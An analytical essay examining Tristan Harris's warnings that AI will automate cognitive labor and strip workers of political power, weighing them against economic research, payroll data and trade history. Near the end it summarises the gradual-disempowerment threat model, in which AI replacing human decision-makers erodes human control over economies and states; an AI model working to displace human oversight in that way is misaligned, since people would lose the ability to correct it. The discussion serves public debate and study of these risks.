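# Tristan Harris on AI, Job Loss and the Political Power of Workers

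## Who Tristan Harris is and what he says AI companies are trying to build

Tristan Harris is an American technology critic and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns about software's effects on society. In several interviews since late 2025, he has argued that AI companies are racing to automate all mental work. He says people will lose jobs faster than they can retrain, and that workers will then lose their say in politics once nobody needs them.

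Harris came to AI from social media. Ferriss introduces him in *Fighting Skynet and Firewalling Attention* as a childhood magician who worked with Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab and ran Apture, a start-up that Google bought. At Google, he circulated a long slide deck about distraction in 2013 and became a design ethicist. The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* made him famous. He told Making Sense (2026) that friends inside AI laboratories called him in January 2023 to warn that a jump in capabilities was coming. Until then, he had not taken the risk seriously.

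Harris analyzes AI companies as he did social media companies, by looking at their incentives. He likes to cite the investor Charlie Munger's idea that if you know the incentives, you know the outcome, and he believes this let him foresee what the competition for attention would do to social media. Incentives are a good guide to what companies will attempt, but less so to whether or when they will succeed.

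Harris's statements about work cluster between October 2025 and April 2026. He discussed entry-level jobs with Jon Stewart in The Daily Show's *Tristan Harris* (2025), which aired on 6 October. He gave the fullest version of his argument on 27 November, when Steven Bartlett interviewed him for more than two hours in The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). The Prof G Pod's *The AI Dilemma with Tristan Harris* (2025) followed on 23 December. In 2026 he made similar points on The Great Simplification in March, on Modern Wisdom on 2 April (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), and on Making Sense on 10 April. Examples of him making the argument about jobs in 2024 are hard to find. The closest is that Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, recalled Harris telling him all this "a couple years ago".

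### What he says the companies want

On The Diary Of A CEO, Bartlett asked Harris what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is and how it differs from ChatGPT. Harris answered that the companies are racing to "replace all forms of human economic labor", not to give people a chatbot, and he attributed that aim to the mission statement on OpenAI's website, "or all the websites". He then narrowed this to cognitive labor, such as marketing, writing, illustration and coding. He uses AGI to mean a system that can do all such work.

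OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company thus chose to define general intelligence by performance at paid work rather than by reasoning or learning. An employer who can buy a system that outperforms people at most paid work has an obvious reason to stop hiring them, so Harris has a basis for linking AGI to job loss.

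Fortune (2024) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, saw AI as a labor-replacing tool in the long term. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, collects forecasts from the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who all think AI that can outperform people at almost every cognitive task could arrive within about a decade.

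Harris goes beyond OpenAI's text, though. He says "all" where OpenAI wrote "most", and much of the argument with economists depends on that difference. He also treats a definition as a purpose. OpenAI describes what it wants to build as something that outperforms humans, but its stated mission is to ensure that this technology benefits all of humanity. Dismissing that mission as insincere is a claim about what OpenAI really wants, and its website isn't enough evidence to judge that.

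Harris is wrong about the wording on "all the websites". Anthropic describes its mission as ensuring that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI, and Google DeepMind's is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Neither mentions labor. Harris has made the claim more strongly over time. In The Singju Post's transcript of his Modern Wisdom appearance, he calls full replacement "literally the mission statement of all of the AI companies" and adds that the companies are not designing their systems to support human workers.

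Some leaders of these companies have said the opposite in public. James Manyika, a Google executive who spent years at McKinsey studying automation, thinks jobs are harder to automate than Silicon Valley tends to assume, according to Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, warned that replacing software developers with AI tools may be a mistake and attributed the idea to "a lack of imagination". Harris would presumably answer that executives talk differently in private. He and Bartlett exchanged several reports of such talk, but they were mostly second-hand and no outsider can check them.

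His better argument, which he made on Modern Wisdom, is that only replacing human labor could justify the debt the companies have taken on. He infers this from their finances rather than from a mission statement. The inference is reasonable, although an AI that doubled every office worker's output could also earn a great deal without replacing them. Chatbots also matter more to the business than he acknowledged to Bartlett. On The Great Simplification, he said that ChatGPT had about 50 million paying subscribers and that OpenAI needs to show its investors growth in that number.

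Harris thinks AI companies want to automate their own research before any other mental work. At present, human researchers read the latest papers, come up with an idea, write the code and run the experiment. If AI could do all of that, a laboratory could run as many copies of its best researcher as its chips allowed (Harris says 100 million), and each improvement would speed up the next. He thinks every company is trying to make its AI good at programming first because automating programmers' work is a step towards automating AI research. In November 2025, he said that AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of the code at the leading laboratories.

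### Why he thinks AI is different from the tractor

Harris himself raises the objection that people found other work after earlier waves of automation. A century and a half ago nearly everyone farmed, and now about 2 percent of people do. Automatic elevators replaced operators, and banks installed cash machines. He replies that each of those machines did one job. The tractor replaced muscle, and farmhands could move to work that no tractor could do, first in factories and later in offices. A general intelligence would automate work in offices, law firms and laboratories at the same time, which is why he called it "the tractor for everything" on The Great Simplification.

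If new kinds of mental work do appear, Harris asks who will learn them faster, the displaced worker or an AI that has already trained on everything and can multiply itself. A bookkeeper who retrains for a year or two becomes one paralegal, but once a model can do a paralegal's work, every law firm can rent it in the same week.

Workers may even hasten this. Harris told Hagens that companies will keep some people on in the short term to manage AI systems, but the AI can also learn to manage from the data those people supply. On Modern Wisdom he joked that most people's future occupation is coffin builder. This part of the argument seems strongest for work that leaves a digital record, such as code or legal drafting. It is weaker for work whose skills are never written down, because developers have much less to train on.

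Harris argues that cost and competition would push even a company that likes its staff to replace them with AI. He points out that an AI works around the clock, needs no health insurance, and neither complains nor blows the whistle, so he compares AI to a flood of cheap "digital immigrants". He also took up Bartlett's example of Walmart, saying it would go under if it kept its workforce while all its competitors automated theirs.

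This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off when everyone defects. Each retailer gains by automating, but when they all automate, Harris expects mass joblessness and riots, which none of them wanted. On Making Sense, he applied the same logic to AI companies, saying each races to disrupt jobs because it would otherwise lose to a competitor that did.

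Harris's argument about competition explains why companies would adopt AI better than it explains why they would fire people. Competition forces a company to match its rivals' costs and quality, but it can do so in more than one way. If AI triples what a developer can produce, one software company may dismiss two thirds of its developers while another keeps them all and ships three times as much. Which does better depends on whether customers want three times as much software. A company that replaces its people with a system that can do only 90 percent of the job may well lose to a rival that moves more slowly. So competition pushes companies to replace people only when AI alone is cheaper than a person working with AI, and about as good. Harris assumes this because he is talking about AGI, but it isn't true of every system employers can buy before then.

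### The objection from new work

The case against Harris is stronger than "humans always find something new to do," because economists propose a mechanism. Automation makes goods cheaper, so buyers have money left over to spend on other things. Making those things involves new tasks, and people have so far been better than machines at many of them. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *The question is* (2024) cites a finding by the labor economist David Autor and colleagues that 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1940.

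Even the example of the cash machine supports the economists' view more than Harris's. The economist James Bessen has shown that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of American tellers held up for decades.

Harris answers that the new tasks will also be mental tasks, so AI will take them too. This is a good answer if AI really can do everything a mind can do. The figure about 1940 comes from a period when every machine was narrow, so we can't use it to predict the effects of a general one.

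But if AI can do only most things, that answer fails for the rest, which can be worth a lot. When AI does nine tenths of a job cheaply, the job still can't be finished without the last tenth, and whoever can do that part may become more valuable. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, made roughly this argument about the "last mile" of human labor, according to Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, and Manyika similarly argued that it is much easier to automate a task than a job. Both men's companies sell AI, so they have reasons to reassure people. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, whom Platformer interviewed after them, isn't worried about a new class of permanently idle Americans either, though she wants the government to repair the safety net.

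Autor and Thompson (2026) take a less definite position in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They expect transformative AI to change the value of human expertise, not simply eliminate jobs. But their scenarios range from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labor, and they think it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive. Even Autor, the economist behind the 1940 figure, does not treat the historical pattern as a guarantee.

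Economists have one more reply, comparative advantage, which applies even to a machine that is better than people at everything. Suppose an hour of computer time can draft 100 contracts or handle 50 customer calls, while a person can draft one contract or handle two calls in an hour. The machine is far better at both, but it drafts two fewer contracts for each call it handles, while a person drafts only half a contract fewer. It therefore makes sense to leave the calls to people, but only as long as computer time is scarce.

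Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something to do, but whether the work pays enough to live on depends on how scarce computers are. If computer time falls to a dollar an hour, a machine can handle a call for two cents, and no employer will pay a person more than about four cents an hour to do the same work. The comparative advantage argument therefore helps Harris's critics less than it first seems to.

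Some work might stay with people because customers want a human to do it. Harris and Bartlett allow for this in their conversation, in jobs where people are paying for the relationship. Nobody knows how many such jobs there could be.

Harris also makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. He said on The Great Simplification that AI does not have to automate every job to cause serious unemployment. He also told Bartlett that AI built for limited purposes would not replace jobs faster than people can retrain, which implies that he is worried about the pace. A society can adapt to a great deal of automation over sixty years but fail to adapt to the same amount over five, so this claim depends on the change coming quickly.

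### How soon

Harris said on The Diary Of A CEO that he thought AGI would arrive, but that it was not clear how long it would take. From what he hears in San Francisco, he said, most people in the industry believe they will get there "between the next two and ten years at the latest", which is late 2027 to late 2035, counting from November 2025. When Chris Williamson asked him on Modern Wisdom whether language models could lead to AGI, he said other people were far more qualified to comment.

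The titles and headlines were less careful. The episode's title gave the world two years, and The Diary Of A CEO's blurb said AI threatened jobs "by 2027". In February 2026, Fortune went further with the headline *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026), which attributed the warning to Harris. The article itself ties 2027 only to most industry leaders' belief that AGI could arrive as soon as then. The headline took the early end of a range as the date and presented a belief Harris was passing on as his own forecast. Its biggest leap is from the arrival of AGI to the collapse of employment. If a laboratory had AGI in 2027, employers would still have to buy it, learn to trust it and rearrange their work around it, which could take years even under pressure from competitors.

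The range matches what the heads of the laboratories have said publicly. *What Will Remain for People to Do* quotes Hassabis on "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", Sam Altman of OpenAI on "a few thousand days" and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on "as early as 2026". It also grants that there are good reasons to discount such claims. One is that the claims help these men raise money. Harris's informants work for the same companies, so their agreement with their bosses adds little evidence.

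He gave one shorter timeline in April 2026. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he called the industry "extremely close" to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI improves AI without human researchers, and said he thought the companies planned to attempt it within 12 months. The forecast was about work inside the laboratories, and he did not present it as a date for mass unemployment.

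## Digital immigrants and "NAFTA 2.0": his comparisons and the employment record

Harris explains the threat to jobs by comparing AI with two things that already anger many voters, immigration and the loss of factory work to other countries. On The Diary Of A CEO, he asked listeners to imagine "a flood of millions of new digital immigrants" who have the abilities of Nobel Prize winners, work at superhuman speed and accept less than minimum wage. He said anyone who worries about immigration should worry far more about AI.

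### Where the comparison comes from

According to The Singju Post's transcript (2025), Harris credited the digital immigrants comparison to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari had already used it in an interview before a room of chief executives, published in June 2025 as The Wall Street Journal's *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI*. Harari said people fear that immigrants will take jobs, change the culture and seek political power. He said AI would do all three, and that it needs no visa and arrives at the speed of light.

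Harari developed the idea at Davos in January 2026, in a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said AI immigrants would also bring benefits, such as doctors and teachers, but would probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China. He also said he wasn't sure the usual complaints were true of all human immigrants. Harris left out culture, loyalty and Harari's doubt about those complaints. He kept the argument about jobs and stressed the price of AI labor, so his version is narrower than Harari's and easier to check.

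Harris's phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei imagined a future AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Harris's digital immigrants have much the same abilities, so he was describing AI that Amodei expected to build and that employers could not rent in November 2025.

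### Whether AI works for less than the minimum wage

A year later, we can check the price for at least one kind of expert work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. They estimate that a world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right for $116.28 in total, or about $2.33 per calculation. Some of its answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

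The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, or $58 for an eight-hour day. At $2.33 a problem, Astra is cheaper than a physicist paid that wage whenever the physicist would need more than about 19 minutes per problem. Harris's claim about price is therefore true of these calculations by a wide margin.

But somebody had already defined the problems. One asked for a published five-dimensional calculation to be redone in four dimensions, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists also have to construct theories, decide which questions are worth asking and turn those questions into calculations. In their experience, agents are bad at switching to a related, easier problem when the first one proves too hard, and they choose new problems poorly. These are impressions, which they did not try to measure. Still, an employer who wanted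 to replace a physicist would have to pay someone for that part of the job, because the $2.33 covers only the calculation.

AI also costs more on longer work. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish. Astra at its highest setting averaged $26.91 and 1.73 hours per task, or almost $16 an hour, which is more than double the federal minimum wage. GPT-6.1 Sol took about as long and cost $5.33, or roughly $3 an hour. An hourly rate isn't a very good way to compare agents with people, because an agent may do a day of human work in an hour or make no progress in that time.

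### What immigration does to wages

Harris assumes that immigrants push down wages or take jobs, which economists have debated for decades. The best-known test is the Mariel boatlift of 1980, which brought about 125,000 Cubans to Florida and enlarged Miami's labor force by about 7 percent. In a 1990 paper, David Card compared Miami with similar cities and found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers. George Borjas reexamined the boatlift in 2017 and found that wages had fallen by 10 to 30 percent for men who had not finished high school. Other economists replied that his sample was tiny and its make-up had changed.

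The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and concluded that immigration has very little effect on the overall wages of native-born workers over ten years or more. The losses they found fell mostly on earlier immigrants and on people without a high school diploma.

Digital immigrants could still do more damage to wages than human immigrants, who do little partly because they are also customers. A carpenter who moved from Havana to Miami rented an apartment, bought groceries and got his hair cut, so he added to the demand for labor as well as the supply. An AI agent buys nothing for itself. The money an employer saves by using one goes to customers through lower prices, to shareholders, or to the AI company, which spends part of it on chips and electricians. But if AI can also provide most of what those people want to buy, much less of the money ends up as wages.

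AI workers could also arrive in far larger numbers than immigrants. Housing, borders and the cost of moving limit how many people arrive in a year, while the supply of AI workers depends on chips and electricity. Nobody has studied a labor force that doubles in a few years, and research on a 7 percent increase is a poor guide to what would happen. If AI of the kind Harris describes arrives, his comparison understates the threat, even though it relies on a belief about immigrants that most of the research doesn't support.

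### NAFTA and the China shock

Harris also calls AI "NAFTA 2.0". As he tells it, Americans heard in the 1990s that the North American Free Trade Agreement would bring abundance. They got cheap goods at Walmart and on Amazon, but the middle class lost its well-paid jobs, people could no longer buy homes, and populism spread through the world's democracies. He expects AI to do the same to office work, which would move to data centers as manufacturing moved to China.

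NAFTA joined the United States with Canada and Mexico in 1994 and never included China. Harris has merged the agreement with the growth of imports from China, and the two had very different effects. American factories employed about 17 million people when NAFTA began and still did in 2000. They lost more than 5 million jobs over the next decade, after those imports took off.

Most estimates of NAFTA's overall effect are small. Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro calculated in 2015 that its tariff cuts raised American welfare by 0.08 percent. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to trade unions, blamed trade with Mexico for 682,900 lost jobs by 2010. But it reached that figure by converting the trade deficit into jobs, a method many trade economists reject. Some workers did lose badly. Shushanik Hakobyan and John McLaren found that in the most exposed industries, the wages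 of high school dropouts grew 17 percentage points less over the 1990s than those of similar workers in unaffected industries.

Chinese imports did much more damage. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that these imports accounted for about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. In later work with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated that the imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

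Harris's claim about populism is better supported. Autor and his co-authors found that places hit by Chinese imports shifted toward Republican presidential candidates, and Jiwon Choi and colleagues found that counties exposed to NAFTA began shifting away from the Democrats in the mid-1990s. His account is therefore roughly right about the politics of trade, but it is roughly right about the economics only if "NAFTA" is replaced with "China".

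The China shock also supports his more modest claim that AI could do serious harm without automating every job. The loss of 2.4 million jobs over twelve years was hard to absorb, even though American employers lay off about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, because the losses kept hitting the same towns and many of the people there neither moved away nor found comparable work. AI-exposed jobs are spread more widely and the people in them have more education, which should make adjustment easier, unless AI reaches the jobs they would move to at the same time.

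AI looks worse than trade in one respect, because the jobs it takes don't go to workers in another country. When a furniture factory moved from North Carolina to China, people in China got the work. Harris raised the case of the Philippines, where many people work in customer service for foreign companies. If AI takes those jobs, a country that gained from offshoring loses them.

### The 13 percent figure

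As evidence that displacement had already begun, Harris told Bartlett that a Stanford study of payroll data had found "a 13% job loss in AI exposed jobs" among young graduates. The study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The decline is relative to other workers, so it doesn't mean that 13 percent lost their jobs. It also covers all workers in that age group, not just graduates. Angelo's Fortune article on Harris's warning said that AI "is causing" the decline, a claim the economists have been careful not to make.

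Harris's number was also slightly out of date. Two weeks before the interview came out, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had raised their estimate to 16 percent, a change that helps his case. Their August 2026 update gives 19 percent, but it uses a simpler measure, by which the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025. The gap therefore grew by four points in about a year, not the six points between the headline figures.

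For the update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared headcounts with those of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The 19 percent shortfall comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81.

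The firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them, so "job loss" is a misleading name for this. Harris described it better when he told Bartlett that law firms no longer want to hire junior lawyers. He also asked where future senior lawyers would come from. Experienced workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

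The gap also overstates how many young people are out of work. Someone who becomes an electrician because nobody would hire her as a programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, so she counts twice in the gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 percent, although employment grew in every older age group.

### Whether AI is the cause

Google economists who criticized the first version blamed interest rates instead, Fortune (2026) reported. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI barely moved, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude to automate tasks, which is hard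 to explain by interest rates.

Two other results are reasons for more caution. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in an occupation cuts the estimate in half, to about 9 points. This could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is best at what colleges teach, and we can't tell which from the data. Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. That earlier fall accounts for about 13 points of a 30-point relative decline since 2020.

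The most serious problem with quoting 19 percent as a national figure seems to be that a national survey shows a much smaller gap between the most and least exposed young workers. Between 2022 and 2024, that gap was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, an estimate so small that the true gap could easily be zero. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations.

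If AI did cause the whole gap, though, the 21-point shortfall amounts to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs at these firms, because workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample and 57 percent of them were in the exposed occupations. The China shock eliminated between 1.5 and 2 percent of American jobs over twelve years. On this reading, the most favorable to Harris, AI has come close to that in three and a half years, but by the national survey's numbers it has had very little effect.

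### Other countries and other measures

In France, the Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) also reports an apparent slowdown in young workers' employment. The first layoffs it attributes to AI are mainly in finance and IT. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's effect on total employment, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted AI only modestly. The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), found a downturn in programming employment in both France and the United States, while the value the sector produced rose. That looks more like firms needing fewer programmers than a slump in demand for software.

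Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on jobs over the next three years, much milder than Harris expects.

In Britain, too, researchers have found that young people are having more trouble getting hired for AI-exposed work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, dates the start of this trouble to 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so if the trouble began much earlier in the year, something else started it.

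Announced layoffs are even weaker evidence. Angelo cites a count of about 55,000 American layoffs in 2025 to which AI contributed, roughly as many as American employers make on an ordinary day. That count may be too high, since DG Trésor notes that employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In July 2026, McCrory wrote that he saw no significant impact from AI on the American labor market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Unemployment was 4.2 percent, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people use Claude to automate. He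 did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year.

McCrory and the Stanford economists can both be right. Official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or paralegal. Comparing unemployment between occupations will therefore miss people who can't get a first job, and the payroll data suggest they are the ones in trouble. It would pick up dismissals of experienced workers, but McCrory found no sign of those. Amodei's forecast hasn't failed yet, since his five years run until 2030.

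### What payrolls can reveal about future AI

All of these figures describe the effects of AI weaker than the kind Harris is worried about. The Stanford data end in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Payrolls from before an AI existed can't confirm or refute a forecast about what it will do. A fall in the hiring of junior programmers is consistent both with AI replacing senior programmers next and with it stopping at the work juniors do.

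Harari argues against taking comfort from the record so far. He told The Wall Street Journal that a conference in London in 1835 could have dismissed the railways, which had been running for five years without transforming the world. The comparison is a good reason not to relax, but it gives little reason to expect a transformation, because people could have said the same about any new technology that later had little effect.

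The record is more useful for testing Harris's claim that people will lose their jobs faster than they can retrain. If this were already happening, employers would be dismissing experienced workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such pattern by mid-2026, though they cite one study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California. According to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the update, they will now publish the main results every month, so a wave of dismissals at the firms they track should show up soon after it begins.

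## Why he thinks workers will lose political power

Harris thinks automation would take away people's political power as well as their wages. He made this argument on The Diary Of A CEO while discussing with Bartlett who would support people without jobs. When they came to taxing the AI companies, Harris asked how anyone would do that once trillion-dollar companies had more influence over the government than voters. "In a way, this is the last moment that human political power will matter," he said.

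Harris argues that factory workers had power, even though their work was often miserable, because owners couldn't run the factories without them. Workers could form a union and refuse to work until owners listened. If AI does the work, a strike costs the employer nothing. He thinks governments depend on workers too, because they need people to produce things and pay taxes. If nearly all of a country's output comes from AI companies, its government can neglect schools and hospitals without losing much money, and it has a strong reason to keep the companies happy.

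History mostly supports him about factories. In the winter of 1936–37, auto workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan. The company's output fell from about 50,000 cars in December to 125 in the first week of February, and it recognized their union days later. But politicians also helped the strikers. Congress had passed a law protecting unions in 1935, and Michigan's governor refused to use the National Guard to evict the workers. Workers had much less leverage when a machine could do their jobs. When English textile workers smashed the new machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent some 12,000 troops and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime.

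Harris calls the present "a use it or lose it moment", and dockworkers on the American Pacific coast once faced something similar. In 1960 their union agreed to let employers bring in labor-saving machinery, and in return the employers paid about $5 million a year for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The dockworkers got these terms because nobody could yet unload a ship without them. If they had waited until containers were everywhere, they would have had far less bargaining power.

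Harris told Bartlett that people the state no longer needs would become the "useless class", a term he borrowed from Harari. In *Homo Deus* (2016), Harari used it for people who are unemployable, not just unemployed. He meant useless to the economy and the army, not to their families. He argued that governments gave ordinary people rights and health care partly because they needed healthy soldiers and workers. In a later book he added that irrelevance is harder to fight than exploitation, since exploited workers can at least hurt their boss by stopping work.

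### The intelligence curse

In March 2026, Harris used the term "intelligence curse" on The Great Simplification for the part of his argument about governments, in which a country whose GDP comes from data centers invests in them instead of its people. A month later, on Making Sense, he imagined AI providing 50 or 70 percent of America's economic growth within a couple of years. In that scenario, he said, "your bargaining power went away" because companies wouldn't need people's labor and the government wouldn't need their taxes.

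Harris took the idea from *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. They assume that states and companies look after people because people earn them money or can remove them from power by voting or revolting, not out of kindness. For example, a state that relies on income tax gains from good schools, since educated people earn more and pay more tax. Drago and Laine define the intelligence curse as the loss of this incentive to look after people once the money comes from AI instead.

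Their model is the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have worse governments and poorer citizens than one would expect. A ruler who can sell oil doesn't need a productive population to tax. Drago and Laine report that oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine say we will know the curse is taking hold if rich countries come to rely on taxes from AI companies as heavily as these three countries rely on oil or minerals.

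Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives even a bad government some reason to develop other industries. Oil states also need people to pump the oil, staff the ministries and serve in the army, but AI could eventually do all of that. To the common objection that parents will always want human teachers, they reply that parents may well want them, but the government will have no economic reason to fund the schools.

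They also worry that a country that spends its AI revenue on its people could fall behind one that spends it on more AI. They cite research on ancient warfare to show how a technology can change who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power spread to more people. Autonomous weapons could reverse that change by letting a government fight without many soldiers.

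*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a related paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without human participation. As AI replaces people in more roles, these systems could drift away from what people want, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Losing influence over one system makes people more likely to lose it over the others, since a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on changing the laws that protect them. Drago and Laine thank David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, for reviewing drafts of their essays, so we shouldn't count the essays and the paper as independent support for Harris.

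On Modern Wisdom, according to The Singju Post's transcript, Harris described "the gradual disempowerment scenario" as one in which companies, armies and governments replace one decision-maker after another with an AI that does the job better. This differs slightly from the intelligence curse, in which a few rich people hold the power, because even the rich may lose control in Kulveit and Douglas's scenario. Harris moves between the two, sometimes warning about eight future trillionaires and sometimes about AIs that run everything. The difference matters to workers because they could in principle tax a trillionaire.

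### A toy example

A state could become richer and less dependent on workers at the same time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income, such as profits, at 15 percent. AI then doubles the country's output while total wages fall by a third.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 160 |
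| Tax from wages | 18 | 12 |
| Tax from capital income | 6 | 24 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 36 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 33% |

Now suppose the government can either improve schools, which would raise wages by 10 percent, or build power plants for data centers, which would raise capital income by 10 percent. Before AI, the schools bring in 1.8 in extra tax and the power plants 0.6. After AI, the schools bring in 1.2 and the power plants 2.4, so the government has a reason to put the power plants first, as Harris predicts. But he said on Making Sense that the government would have no incentive to invest in its people. In this example it still has some, and would lose it only if wages fell to almost nothing.

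The country could easily afford to compensate its workers. Their income after tax has dropped from 42 to 28, a loss of 14, and the government has 12 more than before. Raising the tax on capital income from 15 to 16.25 percent would cover the other 2. Harris worries that workers would no longer have any way to make the government do this.

The United States today looks much more like the first column. According to the Congressional Budget Office, payroll taxes provided about 35 percent of federal revenue in fiscal year 2024, individual income taxes 49 percent and corporate taxes 11 percent. Wages make up roughly two thirds of the income on individual tax returns, so about two thirds of federal revenue comes from wages when payroll taxes are included. The corporate share fell to about 9 percent in 2025, partly because a new law let companies deduct their investments sooner. Drago and Laine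 tell us to look for a rise in that share, although their measure misses some AI money, such as the income tax that investors pay when they sell shares in AI companies.

### Whether the companies would pay

Harris expects AI companies to be too powerful to tax, but he also expects governments to depend on revenue from them. These predictions are in tension. If lobbyists in the example got the capital income tax cut to 7.5 percent, revenue would fall back to 24, and half of it would come from wages. If they got it abolished, the government would have only 12 to spend and would depend on workers for all of it.

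He could answer that governments want more from AI companies than taxes. He told Williamson that economic growth pays for bigger militaries and better weapons, so a government might favor the companies for fear of falling behind China. I think this argument is better than the one about revenue because it works even if the companies pay very little tax.

The evidence that money already outweighs votes is weaker than Harris suggests. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared almost 1,800 proposed policies with opinion polls. After accounting for what the affluent and organized interest groups wanted, they found that average Americans had almost no influence. But other political scientists reanalyzed the data and found that the middle class and the affluent agreed about 90 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way in only 53 percent of cases. But "affluent"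 here means someone at the 90th percentile of income, so this comparison is little help in judging how much political influence a trillion-dollar company could buy.

### Votes without jobs

Retired people show how much political power voters can have without working. About three quarters of Americans over 65 vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25. Few of the older group work, yet Social Security and Medicare take up around a third of the federal budget, and politicians of both parties are afraid to cut them. If governments looked after people mainly for their labor, pensions should be among the first things cut.

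Retirees have some advantages that a jobless 40-year-old would lack. They paid into the system for decades, and most workers support their pensions because they expect to retire too. But if AI put most people out of work, the jobless would be a majority and wouldn't need anyone else's sympathy to win an election.

Drago and Laine list voting among the reasons states care about people, but they think economic incentives shape institutions, including elections, in the long run. They draw on the historian Ian Morris, who argued that farming societies tended to be rigid hierarchies and that industrial societies became freer because they needed educated workers and wealthy consumers. If that is right, democracy could decay once workers are no longer needed. But India has been a democracy for most of the time since 1947, although its population was mostly poor and rural at the start and only a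 small minority pay income tax even now. The changes Morris describes also took generations, so they can't show that the present is the last moment when voting will matter.

### What oil states show

Harris told Williamson that the resource curse is "a well-known fact in economics", but researchers disagree about whether it is a fact. In a 2011 study of countries going back as far as 1800, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not made countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did begin to hold back democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and started keeping most of the money. Their reply fits Harris's theory quite well, because it ties the damage to who receives the revenue.

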